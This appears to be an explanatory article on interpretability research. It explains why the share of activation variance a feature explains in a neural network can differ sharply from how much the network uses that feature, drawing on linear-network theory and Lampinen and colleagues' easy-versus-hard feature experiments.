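# How much activation variance a feature explains and how much a neural network uses it

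## Features, variance and use: the quantities being compared

A neural network can compute two properties of its input equally well and use them in the same way, yet one may explain most of the variance in its activations and the other very little. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-studied case, a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of bits without error. In one layer, the simpler property explained over half of the variance and the harder one about a twentieth.

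Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers can seldom work out a system's computations from its wiring, so they record its activity and look for structure there. Lampinen and colleagues point out that many of the standard analyses treat a signal's variance as a stand-in for its importance. The distinction between how much variance a feature explains and how much the network uses it therefore matters in practice. Evaluating the assumption behind these analyses requires definitions of features, variance and use.

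### Features and their roles

A simple network is a stack of layers. Each layer holds a row of numbers, one per unit, calculated from the numbers in the layer before. For a given input, the numbers in one layer are that layer's *activations*. They form a vector, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Researchers also call this pattern of activations the layer's *representation* of the input. In most philosophical accounts, a pattern must have some causal effect on behaviour to count as a representation, but here the word means only the pattern, whether or not the network uses all of it.

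The *penultimate layer* is the last one before the outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of that layer's units plus a constant, and the answer to a yes-or-no question depends only on whether this sum exceeds a threshold. The network therefore has to finish any difficult calculation by the penultimate layer.

A *feature* is a property of the input. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), which introduced the two-question experiment, defines a feature's value as the result of applying some function to the input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in activations or change by editing them.

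Some features are linear functions of the input. If the input is a string of bits, "the first bit is 1" is linear, since a weighted sum with all its weight on the first bit gives the answer. XOR, the property that exactly one of two bits is 1, is not linear. It is true for 01 and 10 and false for 00 and 11. If you plot these four strings as the corners of a square, no straight line separates the XOR cases from the others, and any line gets at most three of the four corners right. *Parity* extends XOR to more bits and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For four bits, a weighted sum with a threshold gets at most 11 of the 16 strings right. Changing any single bit always changes the parity, so knowing one bit alone doesn't help predict it. The two-question experiment uses four-bit parity as its hard feature and a single bit as its easy feature.

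The *computational role* of a feature is what the network does with it after computing it. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a network that labels sentences through two separate outputs, one for whether the sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether it is grammatical. Grammaticality is much harder to compute, but the two features have equivalent roles because both go straight to an output. They concede that the difficulty of computing a feature could also be counted as part of its role. Under their definition, if two features have the same role and the network gets both right, any difference in how much variance they carry needs some other explanation.

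### How much variance a feature explains

Feed a network many inputs and the activations of a layer scatter around their average. The layer's total variance is the mean squared distance from that average, which equals the sum of the variances of its units. The *variance share* of a feature is the fraction of this total that the feature's value alone predicts. To measure it, Lampinen and colleagues fit a linear regression that takes the feature's value as input and gives the whole vector of activations as output, and then compute the regression's R² on fresh inputs. Write φ(x) for the activations on input x and f(x) for the feature's value, both with their averages subtracted. The regression picks the vector W that brings W f(x) closest to φ(x), and

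R² = 1 − (mean of ‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖²) / (mean of ‖φ(x)‖²).

W is fit on one set of held-out inputs and scored on another, so a feature that explains no variance can score slightly below zero.

For a binary feature the share has a simple form. Suppose the feature is 1 with probability p, and the activations average μ₀ when it is 0 and μ₁ when it is 1. Let d = μ₁ − μ₀ be the shift between the two averages. For someone who knows only the feature's value, the best guess at the activations is the matching average. The overall average lies at μ₀ + pd, so the guess is a distance p‖d‖ away from it when the feature is 0, and (1 − p)‖d‖ away when the feature is 1. Weighting the squared distances by how often each case occurs gives

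(1 − p) · p²‖d‖² + p · (1 − p)²‖d‖² = p(1 − p)‖d‖².

That is the variance the feature explains, and dividing it by the total variance gives the share.

The variance a feature explains grows with the square of the distance it shifts the activations, so a tenfold gap in variance corresponds to a gap of only about 3.2 times in distance. In the two-question experiment, the easy feature explains half of the variance and the hard one a twentieth, but the easy feature moves the activations only roughly three times as far. The variance explained also depends on how common the feature is, through the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 for a feature present in half of the inputs, 0.09 for one present in a tenth and about 0.01 for one present in a hundredth. A feature present in a hundredth of the inputs can therefore move the activations as far as one present in half of them and explain only about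 a twenty-fifth as much variance. Because the share of variance depends on the inputs as well as the network, changing the mix of inputs changes the share even when every weight stays the same.

The measure captures only a shift in the average activations. Take a layer whose two units copy two random input bits. Its activations determine XOR completely, but they average (½, ½) whether XOR is 1 or 0, so d and the variance share are both zero. This cannot happen in the penultimate layer of a network that answers correctly. There, an output's weighted sum is above the threshold for every input that has the feature and below it for every input that lacks it. The weighted sums of the two average activations must then also fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the averages differ. A feature that the network reports correctly therefore has a nonzero variance share in that layer, though this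 argument does not establish how small the share can be.

When two features are correlated, the regression attributes the same variance to both. Lampinen and colleagues avoid this problem by building datasets in which the features are statistically independent, which is rarely possible with natural data.

### How accurately a probe recovers it

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained to predict a feature from activations. Like an output of the network, it takes a weighted sum of the units and compares it with a threshold. If the probe does well on new inputs, the feature is *linearly decodable*. The regression behind the variance share works in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from the feature. It is therefore penalised for all the variation in the layer that the feature leaves unexplained, whereas a probe can give zero weight to anything that does not help predict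 the feature.

A made-up layer shows that a feature can explain little variance and still be easy for a probe to detect. Features A and B are independent, and each is present in half of the inputs. A shifts the activations by a vector of squared length 40, and B shifts them by a vector of squared length 4, at right angles to the first. By the formula, A explains 10 units of variance and B explains 1. Another 9 units lie in other directions and are unrelated to either feature. The total is 20, so A explains 50% of the variance and B explains 5%. Along the direction of B's shift, the activations take two values, 2 apart, so a probe with a threshold halfway between them detects B with 100% accuracy. A probe for A also gets 100%, with its two values about 6.3 apart. The wider gap makes A's probe more robust to noise, but B's probe also tolerates some. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation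 0.25 along B's direction, the threshold is four standard deviations from either value, and the probe errs about three times in 100,000.

Interference in the direction a probe reads limits the probe. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the output of a linear readout into three terms: the signal from the wanted feature, cross-talk from other features whose directions overlap with the readout's, and a residual. The layer's total variance is not one of these terms. If the shifts for A and B were not at right angles, a probe for B could still read along the part of B's shift that is perpendicular to A's. It would lose some signal but pick up no cross-talk from A.

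A feature can also explain more variance than another and still be harder to probe. Suppose a balanced feature explains half of a layer's variance, and the other half is Gaussian noise along the same direction. The best threshold then classifies only 84% of inputs correctly. The feature's share of the variance is ten times B's, but its probe is clearly less accurate.

A low probe score may mean only that the researcher probed for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75%, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A high score can also mislead, because a probe has its own weights and can memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning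 from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes *control tasks*, which test for this by giving the probe random labels to learn.

### How much the output depends on it

A feature can explain variance, and a probe can recover it perfectly, without the network using it. In the two-question experiment, Lampinen and colleagues note that a probe recovers the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy before training, when the network has not learned to report anything. The probe succeeds because the random weights pass the input bit through.

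Researchers find out what the output depends on by changing or removing part of the activations and observing how the output changes. The relevant property of a direction is its *sensitivity*, the change in output when the activations move a unit distance along it. Suppose the network with the made-up layer has one output for A and one for B, and each output reads the activations along the direction in which its feature shifts them. If B's output has a weight √10 times as large as A's, the two outputs change by the same amount when their features change.

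| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shift in activations | 6.3 | 2 |
| Variance share | 50% | 5% |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of the feature's own output | 1 | 3.2 |
| Change in that output when the feature changes | 6.3 | 6.3 |

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) expresses the importance of a direction as its variance times the sensitivity of the output to it. For a linear output, the exact formula squares the sensitivity and gives the variance that the direction contributes to the output. Under either formula, a direction with small variance can have a large effect if the weights applied to it are large.

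Information can be easy to decode from a network's activations without being used, or used despite being hard to decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count black shapes. They then copied the activations at a single patch from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying from a shape's patch in a two-shape image to the same shape's patch in a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the total count from such patches only weakly. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer. The experiment used one network and about twenty pairs of images, but there is a parallel in human vision. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026),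 in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which an object's category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, while only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

The separation is often partial. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into many small components. Removing 16 components that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own sensitivity flipped 13% of its true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. Ranking high for the probe thus predicted the model's use of a component better than chance, but poorly compared with a direct measure of sensitivity.

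Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence they need. The lowest grade is "some decoder does better with the activations than without them". Accurate recovery of the feature ranks higher, and "intervening on the feature changes behaviour" ranks higher still, with further grades above it. Any variance share above zero is enough for the lowest grade, but a share of 50% gets a feature no higher than a share of 5%.

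### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common way of reducing a layer's many dimensions to a few that can be plotted. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions, the *principal components*, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of their eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The calculation uses only this matrix, not the value of any feature or the weights that lead to the output, so high-variance features come first. In the made-up layer, the first component is A's shift. If the 9 unrelated units of variance are spread evenly over six directions, at 1.5 each, those come next, and B is eighth. Keeping the first seven components would retain 95% of the variance but remove all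 the information about B, which the network needs to answer one of its two questions. Salfati found something similar in the language model GPT-2, where keeping eight directions with about 95% of the variance raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441.

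## Theory: one computation, many possible divisions of variance

In the last section's hypothetical layer, feature B shifted the activations less, but a larger *readout weight*, the weight that multiplies the activations to produce an output, compensated for the smaller shift. The task does not determine how large the shift and the weight must each be. Editing the weights on both sides of a layer can make either feature account for nearly all of the layer's variance without changing any output.

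### A two-unit example

Take a hidden layer with two units, and two independent features a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 with even odds. For each input, the units hold

h = (3a, b).

One output multiplies the first unit by 1/3 to return a, and the other multiplies the second unit by 1 to return b. Both outputs vary between −1 and +1, so the two features appear equally strongly in the network's output. But the first unit has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so a explains 90% of the layer's variance and b explains 10%.

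Suppose we now divide the weights that feed the first unit by 3, multiply its readout weight by 3, and do the opposite to the second unit. The units then hold (a, 3b) and the readout weights are 1 and 1/3, so the outputs are still a and b for every input. The shares of variance have swapped, to 10% for a and 90% for b. PCA would rank a first in the original network and b first in the rescaled one, although the two networks compute the same function.

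The same computation can produce any other split of the variance. If the units' activations are αa and βb and the readout weights are 1/α and 1/β, the outputs are always a and b, while a's share of the activation variance is α²/(α² + β²). A tenfold difference in scale gives a split of about 99% to 1%. Each unit's contribution to the output, measured as its variance times its squared sensitivity, is 1 for every choice of scales.

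### Variance as protection against noise

The versions stop being equivalent once something disturbs the hidden layer. If we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to each hidden unit of the original network, the network gets a wrong only when the noise pushes the first unit past zero. That unit is three standard deviations from zero, so this happens on about 0.1% of inputs. The second unit is only one standard deviation from zero, so the network gets b wrong about 16% of the time. A larger readout weight doesn't lower b's error rate, because it multiplies the noise along with the signal. In the rescaled network, the two error rates swap.

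So a feature's variance measures how much disturbance in that layer the feature can withstand. If the same total variance of 10 were split evenly, each unit would be about 2.2 standard deviations from zero, and each feature's error rate would be 1.3%, down from an average of 8%. A network with noisy hidden units, limited total activity and two equally important features would do best if the features had equal variance.

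The effect of noise depends on where it enters. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to a and b before the scaling, the weights into the hidden layer magnify signal and noise together. The network then gets each feature wrong about 2.3% of the time, regardless of how the variance is divided.

The trained two-question network shows a hint of the same trade-off. Lampinen and colleagues found that a smaller change to the activations flipped its answer about the hard feature than about the easy one, and they suggest that the two features may differ in robustness for this reason.

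### The full set of solutions in a linear network

How far does this freedom go? Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the complete answer for *two-layer linear networks*. Such a network computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where the matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the matrix W₂ holds the readout weights. It can compute only linear functions of its input, but the mathematics is exact.

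The rescaling above is one case of a general move. Take any invertible matrix Q, that is, any linear transformation of the hidden layer that another one can undo, and replace

W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹.

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ equals W₂W₁, so the outputs stay the same for every input while the hidden activations change from h to Qh. In the two-unit example, Q multiplies the first unit by 1/3 and the second by 3. Q can also mix units. If it only rotates or reflects the activations, the distances between them and every feature's variance share stay the same, even though every unit may respond differently than before. The shares can change only if Q stretches some directions more than others.

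These transformations do not produce every solution, because a hidden layer can also carry information that is not needed for the task. Suppose we add to the example a third unit with activation 10c, where c is another independent ±1 feature, and give it readout weights of zero. The outputs are unchanged, but c now explains 91% of the variance, a explains 8% and b less than 1%. The first principal component is now c, which the network does not use.

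Braun and colleagues sort the weights that reach the lowest possible training error into four classes.

| Class | What the weights minimise, besides training error | Hidden activations on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing further | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Squared hidden activations plus squared readout weights | Unique up to rotation and reflection |
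| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Squared weights of both layers | Unique up to rotation and reflection |

The least-squares condition makes the network ignore any input direction that never occurs in the training data. It doesn't otherwise limit the hidden activations for the training data, so the top two rows of the table agree.

Two restrictions keep the hidden activations from being completely arbitrary. The hidden layer has to keep the task-relevant directions of the input distinct, or W₂ could not recover them. And if irrelevant information appears in the directions that W₂ reads, enough of it must also appear elsewhere in the layer for W₂ to cancel it. Within those limits, the hidden activations can take almost any arrangement. Braun and colleagues built a network with 31 outputs that places 16 items in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable), and chose weights that make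 the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. They also let the weights of other networks change randomly while still solving the task. A linear decoder trained on the initial hidden activations of these networks quickly lost accuracy.

In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues call such representations *task-specific*, and call a representation *task-agnostic* if those similarities depend on the choice of weights. Variance shares depend only on the distances between activations, so the training data fix them in a minimum-norm solution but not in a least-squares one.

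### Which advantages force a task-specific representation

Trained networks and brains often have representations that mirror the structure of their tasks. Braun and colleagues tested three advantages a network might gain from this.

Good generalisation does not require it, because among networks that fit one dataset perfectly, the error on a second dataset depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q does not change. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained networks on independent noisy samples of the same problem and checked whether inputs that were close together in one network's hidden layer were also close in another's. Cleaner data made the networks more alike, but more data did not always do so, and more similar hidden layers did not always come with lower error on new data. Their networks did not compute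 identical functions, so this is weaker evidence than the theorem, but it extends to nonlinear networks and real datasets.

A network can also be robust to input noise without a task-specific representation. Input noise of variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss, where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. This term again depends on the weights only through their product. The least-squares solutions minimise this loss, and their hidden activations are nearly arbitrary. The two-unit example behaved the same way when the noise came before the scaling.

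Noise in the weights is different. An error in a readout weight changes the output by that error times the activation, so large activations make the network fragile. An error in a weight of the first layer changes an activation, and the readout weight then multiplies the change, so large readout weights make it fragile too. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

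where X holds all the training inputs. This is the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm solutions, and they alone minimise the loss. Robustness to parameter noise therefore does force a task-specific representation.

In the two-unit example, if the two terms have equal weight, a feature carried at scale α adds a penalty of α² + 1/α², which is smallest at α = 1. The network with activations (3a, b) and its rescaled twin each have a total penalty of 11.1, compared with 4 for a network with activations (a, b). Weighting the terms differently changes the best scale, but it is still the same for both features. Noise added directly to the hidden units would not set a best scale, because it would penalise only the readout weights, and a network could keep reducing that penalty by making all its activations larger.

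Braun and colleagues suggest that different systems may arrive at similar representations because of pressure for parameter robustness, including pressure from training methods that favour small weights. They describe this as a bias of particular training methods, not a general law, so anyone who infers function from a representation has to argue that the bias was present.

### The same freedom in nonlinear networks

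Most networks put a nonlinear function between their layers. A common one is the *ReLU*, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. An arbitrary Q no longer leaves the outputs unchanged, but several edits do:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
- adding a "nuisance" unit with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
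- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies

A fourth edit changes the weights on input directions that never vary in the data. This preserves the outputs on the data but not on every possible input.

Rescaling a ReLU unit changes everything the unit carries, so if two features share all their units, their variance shares cannot be adjusted as freely as those of a and b. Adding nuisance units restores some of that freedom. A single nuisance unit that copies an input bit at a large enough scale can bring that bit's share of the variance arbitrarily close to 100%.

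To test how far these freedoms extend, Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They started from small weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations. Then they altered the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image, though not necessarily for new images. In a stricter test, they used only edits that preserve the outputs themselves, not just the predicted digits, and these also made the representation task-agnostic.

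*Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable* (Grant, Braun and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for small networks that compute XOR. Held-out data can distinguish some alternative solutions, but others produce the same outputs on every possible input. The number of alternatives depends on the nonlinear function and on how many spare units the network has.

The noise results also held in networks trained on MNIST. Braun and colleagues trained networks from eight random starting points, applied each of the four edits, and then added noise. With almost no noise, none of the edits raised the test error. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered weights on unvarying input directions. Those networks tolerated parameter noise as well as the originals did, but the test error rose faster in networks with rescaled, nuisance or duplicated units. Duplicated units caused less damage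 than the other two because the noise in the copies partly averages out. The damage from nuisance units partly follows from how they are constructed, since noise makes their outgoing weights nonzero and their activity then affects the outputs.

### What the theory predicts for an easy and a hard feature

The minimum weight-norm solutions yield a definite prediction about shares. Any linear map splits into *modes*, each of which reads one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength s and writes the result to one direction of the output. In matrix form this is the singular value decomposition, W₂W₁ = USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix S holds the strengths. Braun and colleagues prove that the minimum weight-norm solutions are

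W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where R is any matrix with orthonormal columns. Each layer supplies the square root of the strength. Now suppose that the inputs are *whitened*, meaning uncorrelated and with a variance of 1. The covariance of the hidden activations is then

W₁W₁ᵀ = R√S VᵀV√S Rᵀ = RSRᵀ,

so each mode has a hidden variance equal to its strength s. Two uncorrelated linear outputs of equal strength get equal variance. For one to get ten times as much as the other, it would have to be ten times as strong.

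This is an inference from the theorem, which Braun and colleagues do not apply to easy and hard features. If it held for the two-question network, whose outputs both answer yes-or-no questions about independent, balanced bits, the two features would have equal shares of the variance. This linear theory therefore does not predict the measured tenfold gap.

A linear network cannot compute parity, but *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that avoids this problem. The model treats the penultimate activations as free variables, as though the earlier layers could produce any pattern, and minimises the squared error plus penalties on the activations and the readout weights. Up to rotation, the readout weights in the best solution depend on the targets only through their covariance. Two uncorrelated targets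 of equal variance therefore get equal hidden variance, however hard they are to compute (again an inference from the theorem). Without the penalties, the model has infinitely many solutions, as in the linear case.

In their experiments on robot control, simulated driving and estimating age from faces, real networks' penultimate-layer activations collapsed onto as many principal components as there were targets, as long as training included some *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. So the model describes something that happens in practice. But it assumes that all features are equally hard to build. If harder features end up with less variance, the cause is probably something the model leaves out, such as the work of the earlier layers or the course of training.

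### Which solution training reaches

Braun and colleagues assume no learning algorithm, so their results describe which solutions exist, not which one a network will find. In theories that do include an algorithm, the predicted solution depends on the algorithm's details.

*Gradient flow* is an idealised form of training that follows the slope of the average loss in infinitely small steps. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, note that in linear networks gradient flow keeps the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ constant. In the two-unit example, let u be the weight into a feature's unit and w the weight out of it. Training has to bring uw to 1, while u² − w² keeps its initial value. If both weights start near zero, they end near 1. If this holds for both features, their shares of the variance are nearly equal. If u² − w² starts at 8.9, u ends at 3 and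 w at 1/3. The final division of variance therefore depends on the initial weights.

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual training method, estimates the slope from a few examples at a time, and the resulting noise can erase that record. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives an example in which SGD converges to u² = w² while ordinary gradient descent conserves u² − w². *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the argument to a broad class of symmetries. For deep linear networks, Ziyin and Chuang use a standard approximation of SGD to prove that networks of different depths and widths all end with the same hidden activations, up to rotation and scale, although almost all of the available solutions lack this property.

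Their proof relies on random errors in the training labels. With whitened inputs, their solution implies that a mode's hidden variance is proportional to its strength times the standard deviation of the label noise, so equally strong and equally noisy outputs would again have equal shares. With exact labels, as in the two-question experiment, the gradients vanish at every perfect solution, so this mechanism no longer selects among them. Weight decay also changes the outcome because it balances the sizes of the weights rather than those of the gradients, and Ziyin and Chuang observe that the two balances often conflict.

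*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) hypothesizes that training makes the covariance of a layer's activations proportional to the covariance of the loss gradients at that layer. If so, the loss would be most sensitive to the directions with high variance, and variance would be a much better guide to use. The argument is that gradient noise expands the activations while weight decay shrinks them, and the two have to balance by the end of training. The network with activations (3a, b) violates this proportionality because its high-variance unit has the smaller readout weight. If the outputs for a and b have errors of equal size, the proportionality holds only when a and b have equal shares of the variance.

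Ziyin and colleagues do not expect the proportionality to hold perfectly in every layer, because noisy updates keep the weights moving and the required balances cannot all hold at once. Where it fails, they derive power laws relating the two covariances. In one case, the variance is inversely proportional to the gradient, as in the (3a, b) network. Their theory therefore gives a reason to expect variance and sensitivity to be related in trained networks, but sensitivity may either rise or fall as variance increases.

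None of these theories determines how a nonlinear network will divide its variance between a feature that is easy to build and one that is hard, so researchers have to measure the division.

### An extreme case: computing on encrypted data

In all the examples so far, a linear readout could recover the features the network used. Lampinen and colleagues point out that computation does not require this. *Homomorphic encryption* is a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to the value the same step would have produced on the original data.

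XOR gives a simple example. To hide a bit, draw a random key bit and store the XOR of the two. The stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the original bit was. If you XOR four stored bits together, the result is the parity of the four originals XORed with the parity of the four keys, so anyone who holds the keys can recover the originals' parity. Without the keys, every value in the calculation looks random. As long as each input gets fresh keys, the original bits and their parity explain none of the variance, and no probe can find them. Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can compute any algebraic circuit on encrypted data.

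A trained network is unlikely to work like this throughout. A linear readout has to be able to get the answers from its penultimate layer, so the network would have to decrypt them by then. Speed is a more general obstacle. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they see this as a hint of the practical constraints that push brains and artificial networks toward simpler formats.

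## Networks trained to compute an easy and a hard feature

The linear theory in the last section predicts that two features with equal roles get equal shares of the variance. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained small nonlinear networks to compute two features with equal roles, one harder to compute than the other. The two features' shares of the variance differed, and the researchers varied the features, the data and the type of network to see how general this gap was.

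### The two-question experiment

The network is a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. It has hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and about 60,000 adjustable weights. Its input is a string of random bits, and its two outputs have to report

easy feature = A

hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

where A, W, X, Y and Z are five different input bits. The other bits are noise that the network must learn to ignore. The paper's main text describes strings of 32 bits. The appendix gives the length as 64 and adds that A appears in four positions, so that both features depend on the same number of inputs. The copying matters little, because the gap was only slightly smaller when A appeared once.

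The network can learn the easy feature from the correlation between one input and one output. No single bit helps to predict parity, so the network has to find the right four bits out of 64, which can be chosen in 635,376 ways. The researchers report that the hard feature also takes a larger network, more training steps and more examples to learn.

Lampinen and colleagues trained ten networks from different random initial weights on 4,096 examples. They used all the examples at every step, so training had none of the sampling noise that, in some of the theories above, erases the influence of the initial weights. After training, the networks computed both features correctly on all held-out strings, and the loss for both features was close to zero.

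Each feature determines one output and has no other use, so the two have equal roles by construction. They are statistically independent, depend on different input bits and are each present in half of the examples, so neither has the advantage of being more common. The comparison is cleanest in the penultimate layer, where the network has already done the extra computation that parity requires.

In that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%. When the researchers plotted the first two principal components of one network, the points formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed together in each. The hard feature separated the points along the third component, so anyone who saw only this plot could conclude that the network had learned just the easy feature.

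The two features leave a little under half of the variance unexplained. Much of this variance may not affect the answers, because the two outputs can depend on at most two of the layer's 64 dimensions.

### How the gap develops during training

The researchers followed one run unit by unit. The network reached perfect held-out accuracy on the easy feature after 1,000 steps. It began to learn the hard feature only around step 27,000 and mastered it at step 43,500. Unsurprisingly, the easy feature explained more variance early on, and it had a small lead even before training.

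The easy feature's lead then grew as the networks began to learn the hard feature. The variance explained by the easy feature rose far above its earlier level, even though the networks had long since mastered that feature. It rose fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. The learning curves divide by the total variance at the end of training, so they show growth in absolute variance and not just in the easy feature's share. In the run the researchers followed closely, the largest variance that a feature explained in any single unit rose from around 2 when the network started learning the hard feature to around 50 at the end.

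Lampinen and colleagues suggest some "cooperative pressure" between the features, and their measurements of single units point to a possible mechanism. The units that ended up with the most variance from the hard feature had started with the most variance from the easy one, and their easy-feature variance rose as the network learned the hard feature. If training amplifies a unit because it has become useful for the hard feature, parity, it also amplifies whatever else the unit carries. The cross-entropy loss would not discourage this, because it keeps falling as correct outputs become more extreme, so the weights can keep growing after every answer is right. This explanation fits the measurements, but the experiment does not test it directly.

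Most of the 64 units in the penultimate layer responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one, especially the most active units. A few units that initially carried at least as much signal about the hard feature's input bits as about the easy feature became somewhat more selective for those bits. Many units also carried signals about irrelevant bits, and training amplified these too. This may be because, in a sample of 4,096 examples, an irrelevant bit typically has a chance correlation of about 0.016 with each label, which a network can learn.

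Hard features also tended to have sparser representations, with fewer units carrying them. Only some of the units that initially responded to the easy feature later acquired a signal about the hard one. Someone who can record only a few units is more likely to miss a sparse feature. Suppose that 50 of the 64 units carried the easy feature and 10 carried the hard one. A random sample of five units would miss the hard feature 41% of the time, but would miss the easy feature only about once in 3,800 samples.

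Even in networks that learned the hard feature first, the easy feature explained more of the activation variance at the end of training, so the order of learning cannot fully account for the difference.

### More features, and sequences instead of bits

The gap is not specific to parity. Lampinen and colleagues tried a range of nonlinear features, from AND, which is true only if all four bits are 1, to parity. When they trained MLPs on four features of varying difficulty at once, the differences in variance were similarly graded. They also trained networks on one parity feature together with one to four easy features. With one easy feature, parity appeared on the third principal component. Each additional easy feature moved it down one component, so with four easy features it appeared on the sixth.

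The next experiments used *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a separate vector of activations for each item in a sequence. The transformers in these experiments had an *encoder*, which reads the whole input, and a *decoder*, which then outputs its answers one at a time.

The first task used strings of 40 letters, divided into eight blocks of five. For each block, the transformer had to answer one question about the first few letters:

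- whether they exactly matched a target of one to four letters
- whether all but one of them matched a target of two to four letters
- whether an odd number of them matched a target of four letters

The second question resembles XOR, and the last is the parity problem again. The researchers trained transformers on 128 such datasets and shuffled the order of the answers each time.

Just before the decoder's output, simpler features again explained more variance than complex ones, but the gap was far smaller than in the MLP, and all the features explained between about 40% and 70%. These figures measure something slightly different from the MLP's. In the MLP, the two features share one set of activations, so the more variance one explains, the smaller the other's share. In the decoder, the researchers measured each feature at the step where the network output it, so the features did not have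 to divide a single total. Features that the decoder output earlier also generally explained more variance.

In the encoder's last layer, no feature explained more than about 2% of the activation variance. Complex features still explained less than simple ones there, but features that involved more letters explained more.

The second task used balanced strings of brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformer had to report five properties of each string. In the string ({}[]), for example, the first bracket is round, the first bracket at the deepest level is curly, the greatest depth is 2, the number of outermost pairs is 1, and the largest number of pairs directly inside another pair is 2. The type of the first bracket is the only property that does not depend on the nesting. It explained by far the most variance just before the output. In the encoder,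 the order was nearly reversed, and greatest depth explained the most variance, though only a few per cent.

This evidence is less clean than the evidence from the MLPs. String length correlates with several of the properties, so Lampinen and colleagues had to control for it statistically. The transformers also learned some properties better than others, with held-out accuracies from about 85% to 100%. Across runs, the researchers saw no clear relation between a network's accuracy on a property and the variance that property explained, but the range of accuracies may have been too narrow to reveal one.

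The third task used English sentences from a small artificial grammar. Some had one clause after another ("the child heard that the owl ate"), and others had one clause inside another ("the owl that the child heard ate"). The transformer had to output the sentence's structure, its tense, whether its tone was positive, neutral or negative, and the identity and number (singular or plural) of two nouns. The sentence's structure explained the most variance in the encoder, but the identities of the nouns explained the most just before the output.

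Ease does not explain this last result, because the network has to work out the structure of the sentence to report which noun plays a given role, but can read the tense from the form of a verb. The researchers point to the number of possible answers. The network needs the same analysis of the sentence to report a noun's identity as to report whether it is plural, but identity has many possible values while grammatical number has only two, and identity explained much more variance. Tone, with three values, also explained more than tense, with two.

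A simple calculation gives a sense of how much the number of answers can matter. If a feature has k equally common values, and the average activations for any two of them are a distance d apart, the feature explains a variance of

d²(k − 1)/(2k).

The variance is d²/4 for two values and d²/3 for three, and it approaches d²/2 as the number of values grows. At a fixed distance d, more values can therefore at most double the variance. Any larger difference means the network also moves the activations further apart.

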